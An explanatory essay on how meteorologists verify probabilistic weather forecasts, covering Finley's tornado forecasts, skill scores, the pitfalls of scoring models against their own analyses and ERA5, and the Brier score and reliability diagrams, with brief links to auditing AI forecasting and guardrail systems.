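# Forecast verification in weather prediction as a model for auditing AI

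## What forecast verification is and how weather centres came to rely on it

Forecast verification means measuring the quality of forecasts by comparing them with what happened. Weather services and international forecasting centres do this every day and have decades of scores. The practice matters outside meteorology because developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now build systems that also assign probabilities to events, and auditors have to find out whether those probabilities can be trusted.

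*Forecast verification*, an online guide by a World Meteorological Organization working group (JWGFVR), compares a forecast to an experiment, which nobody would consider complete until its outcome was known. It gives three main reasons for verifying forecasts: to monitor whether they are getting better, to find out what is wrong with them, and to compare one forecast system with another.

### How a forecast is made

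A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Satellites, aircraft, ships and buoys supply millions of observations (Snell, *Behind every forecast*, 2026), but these leave gaps and contain instrument errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that forecasts for the whole globe, fills the gaps with a short forecast from its own model. It combines the two using a procedure called four-dimensional variational data assimilation (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). Roughly, the procedure searches for the state of the atmosphere that best fits both the observations and the short forecast, giving more weight to whichever has smaller expected errors. The result is called the analysis, and it is the centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at one time. A reanalysis applies the same method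 to past decades using one fixed system. ECMWF's ERA5 is the best-known example.

The next forecast starts from the analysis. In numerical weather prediction (NWP), which weather services have used since the 1950s, a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid, uses physical equations to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this step until it reaches the time being forecast. The lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. For example, a forecast issued at noon on Monday for noon on Thursday has a lead time of 72 hours. Small errors in the analysis grow during the computation, so forecasts usually get worse as lead time increases.

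Since 1992 ECMWF and its American counterpart have dealt with this growth by running the model many times. Each run, or member, starts from a slightly different state or uses slightly different approximations, and the whole set is called an ensemble. ECMWF now runs 51 members four times a day, forecasting up to 15 days ahead on a grid with a spacing of about 9 km (Kocsis and Baran, 2026, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*). If 17 of the 51 members predict rain in a town on Thursday, the simplest reading is a one-in-three chance of rain. The ensemble's spread is the standard deviation of the members around their mean, and a wide spread signals an uncertain forecast.

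An AI weather model learns from past weather data, rather than from physical equations, how to advance the atmosphere from one analysis date to the next. In use, it takes each state it predicts as the start for the following one (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). Huawei, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA built early examples. ECMWF's own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), went into operation on 25 February 2025 beside the centre's physics-based model. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures, using about a thousandth of the energy. It added a 51-member AI ensemble on 1 July because, it said, users get much more from a full range of scenarios than from a single forecast (ECMWF, 2025). *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead on 4 December 2026.

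Most of the AI models still depend on physics-based modelling. They use ERA5 and the analyses of ECMWF's physics-based system both for training and as the starting point of each forecast, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF is now testing a model that forecasts directly from observations and needs no analysis. Physics-based models also still forecast some things better. Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles on wind speed at more than 9,000 stations between July and November 2025, and before any statistical correction the physics-based one was substantially better at every lead time. Whether AI or physics-based models forecast better therefore depends on what one measures and how, a problem meteorologists first met in the nineteenth century.

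### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day he stated, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions over the next several hours were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He then counted "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

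| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley had 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses. Including the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, he was right 96.6% of the time, and he published percentages of this kind as his result. He also admitted that his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some tornadoes may have gone unreported and been recorded as "no tornado".

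Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out what he called a "serious fallacy". Tornadoes are so rare that a person who knew nothing about weather and always said "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%, which is a higher score than Finley's by his own measure.

Gilbert's remedy was to ask how many hits luck alone would produce. Finley forecast 100 tornadoes, and tornadoes occurred in 51 of 2,803 cases, so 100 warnings scattered at random would score about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from the hits and divided by the number of cases in which a tornado was either forecast or observed, less the same 1.8:

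(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.216

A perfect forecaster gets 1 and a random one gets 0. Gilbert described the surplus of hits over luck as a product of "skill in inference", and skill is still the word. It now means improvement in a score over a baseline, and the usual formula is

skill = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

The baseline can be random guessing, persistence (assuming the weather stays as it is) or climatology, the long-run distribution of weather for a given place and season. H. H. Clayton argued for climatology in 1889. He reasoned that everyone ought to know the climate of the place they live in, so forecasts have value only where they do better than stating well-known climatic facts. He also objected that Gilbert had taken the frequency of tornadoes from the period under test instead of from earlier records. Forecasters still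 face this problem. Leutbecher (2024) warns in *Ensemble Verification I*, a course for ECMWF trainees, that a baseline from the test sample can produce fictitious skill.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecaster appears skilful. Measured by the fraction of correct forecasts, Finley's skill is 36% relative to random forecasts with the same number of warnings, according to *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from the Australian research centre CAWCR. Relative to a forecaster who always says "no tornado", it is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −86%. Both figures are correct. The second is so low because the fraction correct gives false alarms and missed tornadoes equal weight, and Finley had 72 false alarms and 28 hits. People living in the path of a tornado would probably not weigh the two errors equally.

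Other critics soon followed. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed taking the share of tornado cases that drew a warning and subtracting the share of non-tornado cases that did, which gave Finley a score of 0.523. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, possibly the first attempt to calculate what weather forecasts are worth. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle worked out the 36% figure in 1888 but claimed no scientific value for it. He thought that averaging success rates over such different kinds of forecast was worthless, and that correcting the average for luck only hid the problem. Meteorologists later rediscovered several of these measures and still use them, mostly under newer names.

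By then verification was already part of official work. The US Signal Service and the German marine observatory both had rules for checking their forecasts in the 1880s, though Clayton complained that the rules left too much to personal judgment. The number of forecasts available to verify grew enormously after 1965, when the US National Weather Service began routinely issuing probabilities of rain across the country. Few other fields had so many stated probabilities with known outcomes. From 1992, ensemble forecasts provided probabilities for any quantity a model computes.

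### The joint distribution and the attributes of a forecast

Finley's results yield 0.966, 0.523, 0.355 or 0.216, depending on the formula. All four numbers come from the same table, but a reader cannot reconstruct the table from any one of them. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) made the table itself the object of study. It defines verification as the study of the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, meaning how often each possible forecast occurs together with each possible outcome. A score summarises that distribution and loses some of the information in it.

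Writing f for the forecast and x for the observation, one can split the joint distribution in two ways:

p(f, x) = p(x | f) · p(f) = p(f | x) · p(x)

The first split groups the cases by forecast and shows how often a tornado followed. A tornado came 28% of the time when Finley forecast one and 0.9% of the time when he forecast none. The second split groups the cases by outcome and shows how often he had forecast a tornado. He had done so in 55% of the cases with a tornado and 2.6% of the cases without one. Both splits show that his forecasts were informative, which is hard to see from the comparison of 96.6% with 98.2%.

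Meteorologists have names for the different qualities a set of forecasts can have:

- Bias is the difference between the average forecast and the average observation. Finley forecast 100 tornadoes where 51 occurred, so he forecast them about twice as often as they came.
- Accuracy is the average closeness of forecasts to observations.
- Reliability is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that rain falls on about 30% of the occasions with a 30% forecast. AI researchers call this calibration.
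- Resolution is the degree to which outcomes differ from one forecast value to another, as with Finley's 28% and 0.9%; it is the part of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, that rewards separating likely from unlikely cases.
- Discrimination is the degree to which forecasts differ between occasions when the event occurs and occasions when it does not, as with Finley's 55% and 2.6%.
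- Sharpness is the tendency of forecasts to depart from climatology, towards 0% or 100% in the case of a probability, whether or not they turn out right.

A forecaster can have one of these qualities and lack the rest. Someone who gave every district a 1.8% chance of a tornado, every time, would have been perfectly reliable over Finley's three months and of no use to anyone. Leutbecher makes the general point: in a stable climate, climatology is perfectly reliable, so reliability alone does not imply skill. The reverse also happens. A forecaster who was wrong on every single occasion would separate tornado cases from the others without error, and a measure that Doolittle proposed in 1885 awards such a forecaster full marks. (Anyone who noticed could simply turn the forecasts around.)

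Studying the full joint distribution requires a count for every combination of forecast and outcome. Yes-or-no forecasts need four counts, and forecasts with eleven possible probabilities and two outcomes need 22. Temperature forecasts in whole degrees over a 40-degree range need 1,600, most of them based on few cases or none. Brooks and Doswell (1996) accept that evaluators must compromise between completeness and the size of the dataset, but argue for keeping as much of the information as possible. In practice, weather centres publish several scores side by side.

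A forecast's quality is also different from its usefulness. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but doesn't help anyone make a decision. A forecast that predicts a violent storm in slightly the wrong place may score badly and still help a forecaster prepare a warning.

### Anomaly correlation

One score turns up so often in comparisons of global models that it needs its own definition. Any forecast map that makes the tropics warmer than the poles will resemble the true map, and this resemblance takes no skill. The anomaly correlation removes it by subtracting climatology from both maps before comparing them. With x for the forecast, y for the observation or analysis, and C for the climatological mean at each point,

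AC = Σ(x − C)(y − C) / √[ Σ(x − C)² · Σ(y − C)² ]

A value of 1 means the forecast departures from normal have exactly the observed pattern, and 0 means they have no relation to it. The formula also works on a series of days at one place. JWGFVR apply it to ten daily temperature forecasts for a place where the normal temperature is 14°C and get 0.904.

The anomaly correlation depends on the pattern of the departures and is unaffected by their overall size. Doubling every forecast departure in that ten-day example leaves it at 0.904 but raises the root mean square error, the typical size of a miss, from 3.2°C to 5.6°C. Centres therefore report the two together.

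### From weather models to AI world models

An AI world model is a system that assigns probabilities to states of the world or predicts what an observer will see next. An AI weather model is a narrow example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a far broader one called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would carry explicit uncertainty, so that when several theories fit the evidence, the answer reflects all of them and avoids overconfidence. Scientist AI is also intended as a guardrail on other AI systems. When an AI agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability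 were too high.

Such a guardrail depends on accurate probabilities, and measuring their accuracy raises Finley's problem again. If one proposed action in ten thousand is harmful, a guardrail that always answers "safe" is right 99.99% of the time. An auditor would need a baseline, a score that does not reward always answering "safe", and enough harmful cases to compute that score.

Meteorologists are still working out how to verify AI weather models. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, consider the core methods of verification well established but leave open how far meteorologists must adapt them to AI. They caution that most evaluations so far cover a few years at most, and they warn that the needs of AI systems could come to shape the methods meant to check them. Meteorologists can at least compare forecasts with new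 observations from thousands of stations every day. It is unclear which of their methods auditors can use for AI systems that forecast elections and wars or simulate environments, and how many of those methods work only when outcomes arrive so often.

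## Scoring against observations or against the model's own analysis

Verifiers score a forecast against a record of what happened. Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, so they use either instrument readings, mainly from surface stations and weather balloons, or an analysis, which blends such readings with a short forecast from a forecasting centre's own model. Both contain errors. The choice between them can change a system's score as much as years of model development can, and sometimes changes which system appears best.

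### What stations and balloons measure

The main reason to score against observations is that a thermometer reading does not depend on whose forecast is being tested. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) adds that businesses and the public mostly use forecasts for particular places, so testing at stations comes close to what they experience.

Uneven coverage is the main weakness of scoring against observations. Stations and balloon launches cluster on land and in richer countries, so an average over all of them is a poor measure of forecast quality over the oceans. Instruments also age, fail and pick up radio interference. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (2024) describes how meteorologists in Australia traced a bias in automated wind forecasts to third-party stations with anemometers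 at non-standard heights. The bad readings had contaminated the analysis used to calibrate the forecasts.

ECMWF looks for faulty readings by comparing each one with its model's short forecast for the same time and place. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large difference can reveal a broken sensor, because the model has not yet used the reading. The method needs care in verification, because discarding every reading that disagrees with the model also removes the evidence of some of the model's worst errors.

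Even a perfect instrument measures one point, while a model computes an average over a grid cell. Suppose a thunderstorm drops 30 mm of rain on a gauge, but the surrounding 9 km cell averages 5 mm. A model that predicted exactly 5 mm appears to miss by 25 mm. The same mismatch occurs in mountains, where a station on a 2,500 m summit can be four or five degrees colder than a model cell with an average height of 1,800 m. Meteorologists call this mismatch representativeness error and usually count it as part of the observation error, since it affects a score in the same way.

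An analysis avoids some of these difficulties because it covers the whole globe, comes on a grid like the forecast's, and often has smaller random errors than single instruments do. Its drawback is that it contains the model's own short forecast.

### Why a model looks better against its own analysis

Write the forecast as the truth plus an error e_f, and the analysis as the truth plus an error e_a. Subtracting one from the other removes the truth and leaves e_f − e_a. If neither error has a systematic part, the mean squared difference is

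mean of (e_f − e_a)² = var(e_f) + var(e_a) − 2 cov(e_f, e_a)

The verifier wants the first term, the forecast's real error variance. The second term makes the forecast look worse than it is. The third makes it look better when the forecast and analysis errors tend to have the same sign, which they often do because the same model helped produce both the forecast and the analysis.

Suppose the forecast error variance is 1.0, the analysis error variance is 0.5 and the correlation between the errors is 0.6. The covariance is 0.6 × √(1.0 × 0.5) = 0.424. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances gives a measured error variance of 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.85 = 0.65, about a third below the forecast's true error variance. With these variances, any correlation above about 0.35 makes the measured value too low.

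A rival centre's forecasts can be more accurate and still score worse against the same analysis. If the rival's error variance is 0.7 and its errors are uncorrelated with those of the analysis, its measured error is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, nearly twice the 0.65 of the less accurate forecast.

Scoring a forecast against the model's own analysis can hide systematic errors entirely. If a model runs 1°C too warm in the tropics and also makes its analysis 1°C too warm, the two agree and the score shows no bias.

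In the extreme case, a centre's analysis ignores all observations, and each new analysis is the model's previous short forecast. Today's three-day forecast and the analysis three days from now are then the same computation, so the measured error is zero at every lead time, however far the model has drifted from the real weather.

The advantage fades as lead time grows, because the forecast error becomes much larger than the analysis error and less correlated with it. With a forecast error variance of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the measured value is 10.05. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) lists 2022 scores for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble against both ERA5 and the centre's own analysis, and they follow this pattern. The table gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for probability forecasts in which lower is better.

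| Quantity and lead time | CRPS against ERA5 | CRPS against own analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 m above ground, 1 day | 0.41°C | 0.30°C | −27% |
| Temperature 2 m above ground, 5 days | 0.61°C | 0.55°C | −10% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, 1 day | 0.38°C | 0.31°C | −18% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, 5 days | 0.77°C | 0.75°C | −3% |
| Geopotential at 500 hPa, 1 day | 23.9 m²/s² | 21.0 m²/s² | −12% |
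| Geopotential at 500 hPa, 5 days | 115 m²/s² | 114 m²/s² | −1% |

The 850 hPa level is about 1.5 km up. Geopotential at 500 hPa measures the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km, and describes the large-scale flow. One cannot tell from these figures which reference is closer to the truth. ERA5 comes from an older version of the same ECMWF model, so scoring against it may also make the ensemble look better than it is, though by less.

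### How rankings change with the analysis

The TIGGE archive has allowed meteorologists to test how much the choice between observations and a model's own analysis matters when centres compete. It holds ensemble forecasts from 13 weather centres and has been running since October 2006, according to *TIGGE at 20* (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026).

In *TIGGE*, Park, Buizza and Leutbecher (2008) used the archive's early data to compare up to eight ensembles. They found that the centres' analyses of the current weather, from which the forecasts start, differed considerably. Averaged over the tropics, the analysed temperatures at 850 hPa differed by almost 2°C.

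They then took 62 forecasts from spring 2007 by each of three centres (ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the American centre NCEP) and scored them against each centre's analysis and against the mean of the three. The choice of analysis had a small effect on scores for 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere, mainly in the first two days, and a very large effect on scores for 850 hPa temperature in the tropics. Each ensemble scored highest against its own centre's analysis.

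The ranking of the ensembles also changed. When each ensemble was scored against its own analysis, the UK ensemble was best for tropical temperature in three of four periods, while ECMWF's did worse than many others. After Park and colleagues corrected the forecasts for bias and scored them all against ECMWF's analysis, ECMWF's ensemble beat the UK one.

Part of the UK's original lead came from the baseline. The skill score compared each ensemble with a climatology from ERA-40, an earlier ECMWF reanalysis. The UK analyses differed systematically from ECMWF's, so the ERA-40 climatology predicted them badly and was easier for the UK ensemble to beat. For example, if two ensembles both have an error score of 0.10, the one compared with a baseline that scores 0.15 has a skill of 33%, while the one compared with a baseline that scores 0.20 has a skill of 50%. The gap between the UK and ECMWF ensembles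 was much smaller in raw error scores than in skill.

The second ranking is not neutral either. Park and colleagues had sensible reasons for choosing ECMWF's analysis: it had the finest grid, single forecasts started from it had the lowest errors, and its values lay in the middle of the range. But bias correction removes only average differences, so ECMWF's forecasts could still share more random errors with ECMWF's analysis than the UK forecasts would. The study shows that the ranking depends on the reference, but it does not establish which ensemble was better in the tropics.

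Other comparisons have been less sensitive to the choice of reference. *Comparing TIGGE multi-model forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts* scored a combination of several centres' ensembles and a statistically corrected ECMWF ensemble against two reanalyses and against observations, and the results barely changed with the reference. The correction had already removed systematic errors from ECMWF's forecasts, which may explain much of the difference from Park's tropical result.

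### Common remedies

Many centres score each forecast against the analysis of the centre that made the forecast. Gupta and colleagues note that this is the World Meteorological Organization's standard for physics-based models, and that the organization's rules for exchanging scores also fix details such as the grid. Scoring this way gives every centre an advantage, so it is roughly fair if the advantages are similar in size. They may not be, because a centre whose analysis gives little weight to observations gains more than one whose analysis follows them closely.

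A single shared analysis gives everyone the same target, but it favours the centre that produced it and any centre with a similar model. Averaging several analyses weakens this advantage. The analysis can also come from a separate run of the forecasting system. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) reports that this reduces the correlation between forecast and analysis errors but requires extra computation. It also recommends particular caution with forecasts a few hours ahead, because the two errors are unlikely to be independent.

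If two analyses have a common origin, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Gupta and colleagues make this point about ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, which use much of the same data and similar software. The difference between the two is probably smaller than ERA5's actual error.

Independent observations remove the covariance term. If the forecast error variance is 1.0 and the observation error variance, including representativeness error, is 0.5, the mean squared difference between forecast and observation is 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 recovers the forecast error variance. However, the observation error variance is hard to determine. If it is assumed to be 0.5 but is actually 0.8, the mean squared difference is 1.8 and the corrected value is 1.3 instead of 1.0.

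Correcting for observation error is often unnecessary when ranking forecasts by mean squared error, because independent observation error adds the same amount to every forecast's score. But it does change percentage improvements. If a new model lowers the real error variance from 1.0 to 0.7, the improvement is 30%. Observation error with a variance of 0.5 raises those figures to 1.5 and 1.2, so the measured improvement is 20%. Observation error also distorts comparisons of an ensemble's spread with its error.

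Scores for probability forecasts need a more complex correction than subtraction. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) extends Murphy and Winkler's framework by treating forecasts, observations and their errors as one joint distribution. It credits a 2017 paper by Ferro with a way to account for verification error when computing a score.

Researchers can avoid the problem completely only in a simulation. They treat one model run as the real atmosphere, generate artificial observations from it and test a forecasting system on those observations. They then know the true state at every point, but only for a simulated atmosphere.

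### AI models trained and scored on ERA5

ERA5 is the usual training set for AI weather models, and many studies also test the models against it. Training fits a model to ERA5, including its errors. Suppose ERA5 winds are 1 m/s too weak over some mountain range. An AI model will learn the same error, and a test against ERA5 will count its predictions as correct. A physics-based model that gets the wind right will be scored as 1 m/s too strong. Holding back some years for testing does not help, because ERA5 has much the same errors in those years.

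Rain is probably the worst case. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, point out that ERA5 does not directly use precipitation measurements such as those from radar, and that its rainfall often differs greatly from rain gauge readings. That rainfall is largely what ECMWF's model computed from other data, so it is closer to the limiting case of an analysis that ignores observations.

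Starting a forecast from ERA5 also gives a model an advantage. ERA5's producers combine observations over 12-hour windows, so its state for noon includes observations from the following nine hours. Gupta and colleagues found that an AI model started at midnight or noon gained the equivalent of three to six hours of lead time over one started at 6 am or 6 pm (all in universal time), when ERA5 includes only the next three hours of observations. Forecasters working in real time have neither these later observations nor ERA5 itself, which arrives five days late.

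A benchmark can score different models against different analyses. In WeatherBench 2, a widely used comparison of AI and physics-based models, some models start from ERA5 and are scored against it, while others start from ECMWF's operational analysis and are scored against that. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, cite this as a reason to doubt whether direct comparisons are meaningful. ECMWF's early test of Huawei's Pangu-Weather avoided the mismatch by starting Pangu-Weather and the physics-based model from the same analysis. The test then scored both against the operational analysis and against temperatures at European surface stations, as *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) describes.

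The problem gets worse when AI also produces the analysis. Gupta and colleagues built HealDA, an AI system that turns 24 hours of observations into a global analysis in under a second. Its analyses of humidity and some other quantities lack small-scale detail, so they are smoother than ERA5. The team scored three ensembles on humidity about 3 km up, first against ERA5 and then against HealDA's analysis. Against ERA5, the ensemble started from HealDA trailed the other two by about 18 hours of lead time. Against HealDA's analysis, all three scored better, including ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. The team estimates that a decade of traditional model development gains about 24 hours.

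The forecasts were the same in both tests, but they generally scored better against HealDA's analysis because a smooth reference is easier to match. In the extreme case, a forecaster who always predicts climatology gets a perfect CRPS of 0 if the reference is also climatology, even though the forecasts are worthless. Geopotential at 500 hPa was an exception, with unchanged or slightly worse scores against HealDA's analysis, because it has little fine detail to lose. Gupta and colleagues conclude that comparisons between systems should use one fixed reference that no AI system produced, such as ERA5, an operational analysis or observations. The same advice applies to other cases where one AI system grades another.

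ERA5 satisfies that condition, but it does not solve the problem of models trained on ERA5, whereas station data can. Gupta and colleagues tested HealDA by starting six-hour forecasts from it and from ERA5, then comparing them with instrument readings from the following six-hour window, which neither analysis had used. The forecasts started from HealDA had slightly larger errors for every quantity, most clearly for winds about 10 km up. HealDA also differed most from ERA5 in the upper atmosphere, so in this case the comparison with ERA5 agreed with the comparison with instrument readings.

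McGovern and colleagues based their benchmark of extreme events on observations for the same reason. It uses hourly station temperatures for heat waves and freezes, storm reports for severe thunderstorms, and official tracks for tropical cyclones. It falls back on ERA5 where public observations are missing, and ERA5 is the only reference for atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain. Bröcker and colleagues also want benchmarks to include real observations, but warn that interpreting them takes expertise many AI developers lack.

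Scoring against station observations also has biases. Kocsis and Baran found that, at surface stations, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast wind better than its AI ensemble. The AI model's grid spacing is about 30 km, against 9 km for the physics-based one, so some of the gap may be representativeness error. This matters to a researcher asking which model better represents the atmosphere, but hardly to someone who needs the wind at a particular place, since the forecast is less accurate there whatever the cause. ECMWF publishes scores against both analyses and observations, which seems right because each has faults the other lacks.

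ECMWF is producing ERA6, a successor to the ERA5 reanalysis with a grid spacing of 14 km instead of 31 km, and expects to publish the first data towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). Scores against ERA6 will not be directly comparable with older scores against ERA5, so developers will have to rescore old models against ERA6 to measure progress.

### Forecasting observations directly

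Training on observations alone is a more radical way to break the link between model and truth. Forecasters have long done something similar to predict rain a few hours ahead by extrapolating radar images. Doing it for the whole globe is harder because, as *DAWP* (2025) explains, the observations are irregular and do not lie on a grid.

ECMWF's AI-DOP (direct observation prediction) uses no reanalysis in training and no analysis to start a forecast. The model steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows, builds an internal representation of the atmosphere, and predicts future observations on a grid. Its inputs include satellite soundings, surface stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. ECMWF runs two versions in real time every day, with grid spacings of about 100 km and 30 km, and archives the forecasts with the observations for verification.

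Scoring is more direct when a model predicts what a satellite instrument will measure, because verifiers can compare the prediction with the measurement without a physics-based model's errors affecting either one. Experiments with such models on past cases have produced skilful medium-range forecasts, according to ECMWF. In January 2026, Gupta and colleagues considered such results preliminary and judged that useful skill was so far mostly limited to shorter lead times.

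Training on observations can still produce a smaller version of the ERA5 problem. If a station's thermometer reads half a degree too warm throughout the training and test periods, the model can learn the error and score well for repeating it. Verifiers can guard against this by testing on instruments left out of training. Quality control is also harder without a physics-based forecast to compare readings with, and ECMWF lists it among the challenges of running AI-DOP in real time.

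## Scoring probabilities and reading reliability and discrimination diagrams

Once verifiers have chosen a record of what happened, they need a way to compare it with a probability. A single case reveals little. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been a good one, since rain ought to follow one such forecast in five. Verifiers therefore score many forecasts together. Suppose a forecaster issues 200 rain forecasts for one town and only ever says 20% or 80%:

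| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 35% |

### The Brier score

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability x and the outcome y, where y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/n) Σ (x − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. In the example, the 20% forecasts contribute 10 × 0.8² + 90 × 0.2² = 10, and the 80% forecasts contribute 60 × 0.2² + 40 × 0.8² = 28. Dividing the total of 38 by the 200 forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.19.

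Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out what the weather will do. (His version also added the squared error of the "no rain" probability, so his scores are twice today's.)

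To see why his score removes the temptation, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but states x. The score they should expect is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is smallest when x = p. The forecaster therefore does best by stating the probability they believe, which makes the score proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If verifiers used the absolute difference instead of the square, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for forecasting 30%, but only 0.30 for forecasting 0%. Forecasters would do best by rounding every probability to 0% or 100%.

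Proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared four institutions' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its logarithmic score was infinite because at least once it gave zero probability to what then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as an "unforgivable sin". His view seems right for rain forecasts, but less clearly right for a system whose users rely on it never to rule out a disaster.

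### Splitting the score into three parts

Someone who gave a 35% chance of rain every day would score 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, the best possible score for a constant forecast. Relative to this climatology baseline, a score of 0.19 represents a skill of 1 − 0.19 / 0.2275, or about 16%.

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to find out where a Brier score comes from. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Within a group that has stated probability x and observed frequency o, the mean squared error is

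(x − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first part is the forecaster's error in labelling the group. The second is what would remain if the label were right. For the 20% and 80% groups this remainder is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, with an average of 0.165. That is less than climatology's 0.2275, because the forecaster has separated wetter days from drier ones. Putting the pieces together gives

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

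- Uncertainty is the score of climatology, 0.2275.
- Resolution is the mean squared distance between the groups' observed frequencies and climatology. Here both groups are 25 percentage points from 35%, so it is 0.25² = 0.0625.
- The reliability term is the mean squared distance between stated probability and observed frequency. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, so it is (0.1² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.025. A smaller value is better, despite the name.

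And 0.2275 − 0.0625 + 0.025 = 0.19.

Uncertainty depends on the weather, not the forecaster, so Brier scores for different events are hard to compare. In Finley's tornado data, where tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of cases, a forecaster who always gave a 1.8% probability would have scored 0.018. A Brier score of 0.02 would be excellent for the rain forecasts above but worse than climatology for Finley's tornado forecasts.

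### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. Perfectly reliable forecasts fall on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The example has two points, one at 20% across and 10% up, the other at 80% across and 60% up.

Both points lie below the diagonal, so the forecaster's probabilities of rain were too high. They averaged 50%, but it rained on 35% of days. The line joining the points is also too shallow, with a slope of 0.83, because the observed frequency rises 50 points while the forecast probability rises 60. A shallow slope indicates overconfidence, meaning that the forecaster's probabilities differ more than the outcomes justify. Subtracting 15 points from every forecast removes the average bias and isolates the overconfidence. The forecasts become 5% and 65%, against observed frequencies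 of 10% and 60%, so the low forecasts are now too low and the high ones too high. The subtraction reduces the reliability term from 0.025 to 0.0025, so the bias towards rain accounted for nine tenths of the forecaster's unreliability and overconfidence for the other tenth.

Overconfidence is often the main fault in real ensembles. ECMWF's user guide, *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, notes that the curve is commonly shallower than the diagonal and crosses it near climatology. In one of its examples, more than 1 mm of rain fell only about 60% of the time when ECMWF's ensemble had given it a 90% chance six days ahead. The gap between the curve and the diagonal determines only the reliability term of the Brier score, which is 0.025 of the full 0.19 in this example. The guide mistakenly describes the area between them as measuring the Brier score itself.

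Unreliable probabilities can harm users even when the forecasts have skill. A builder might lose £700 by cancelling work on a day that stays dry and £300 by working on a day when it rains. Cancelling saves money on average when the chance of rain is above 70%, so the builder cancels whenever the forecast is 80%. Over the 200 days, the builder cancels on 40 dry days and works on 10 rainy ones, losing £31,000. Ignoring the forecasts and never cancelling would have cost 70 × £300 = £21,000. The forecasts mislead anyone whose threshold lies between 60% and 80%, because it rains on only 60% of the days when this forecaster gives an 80% chance.

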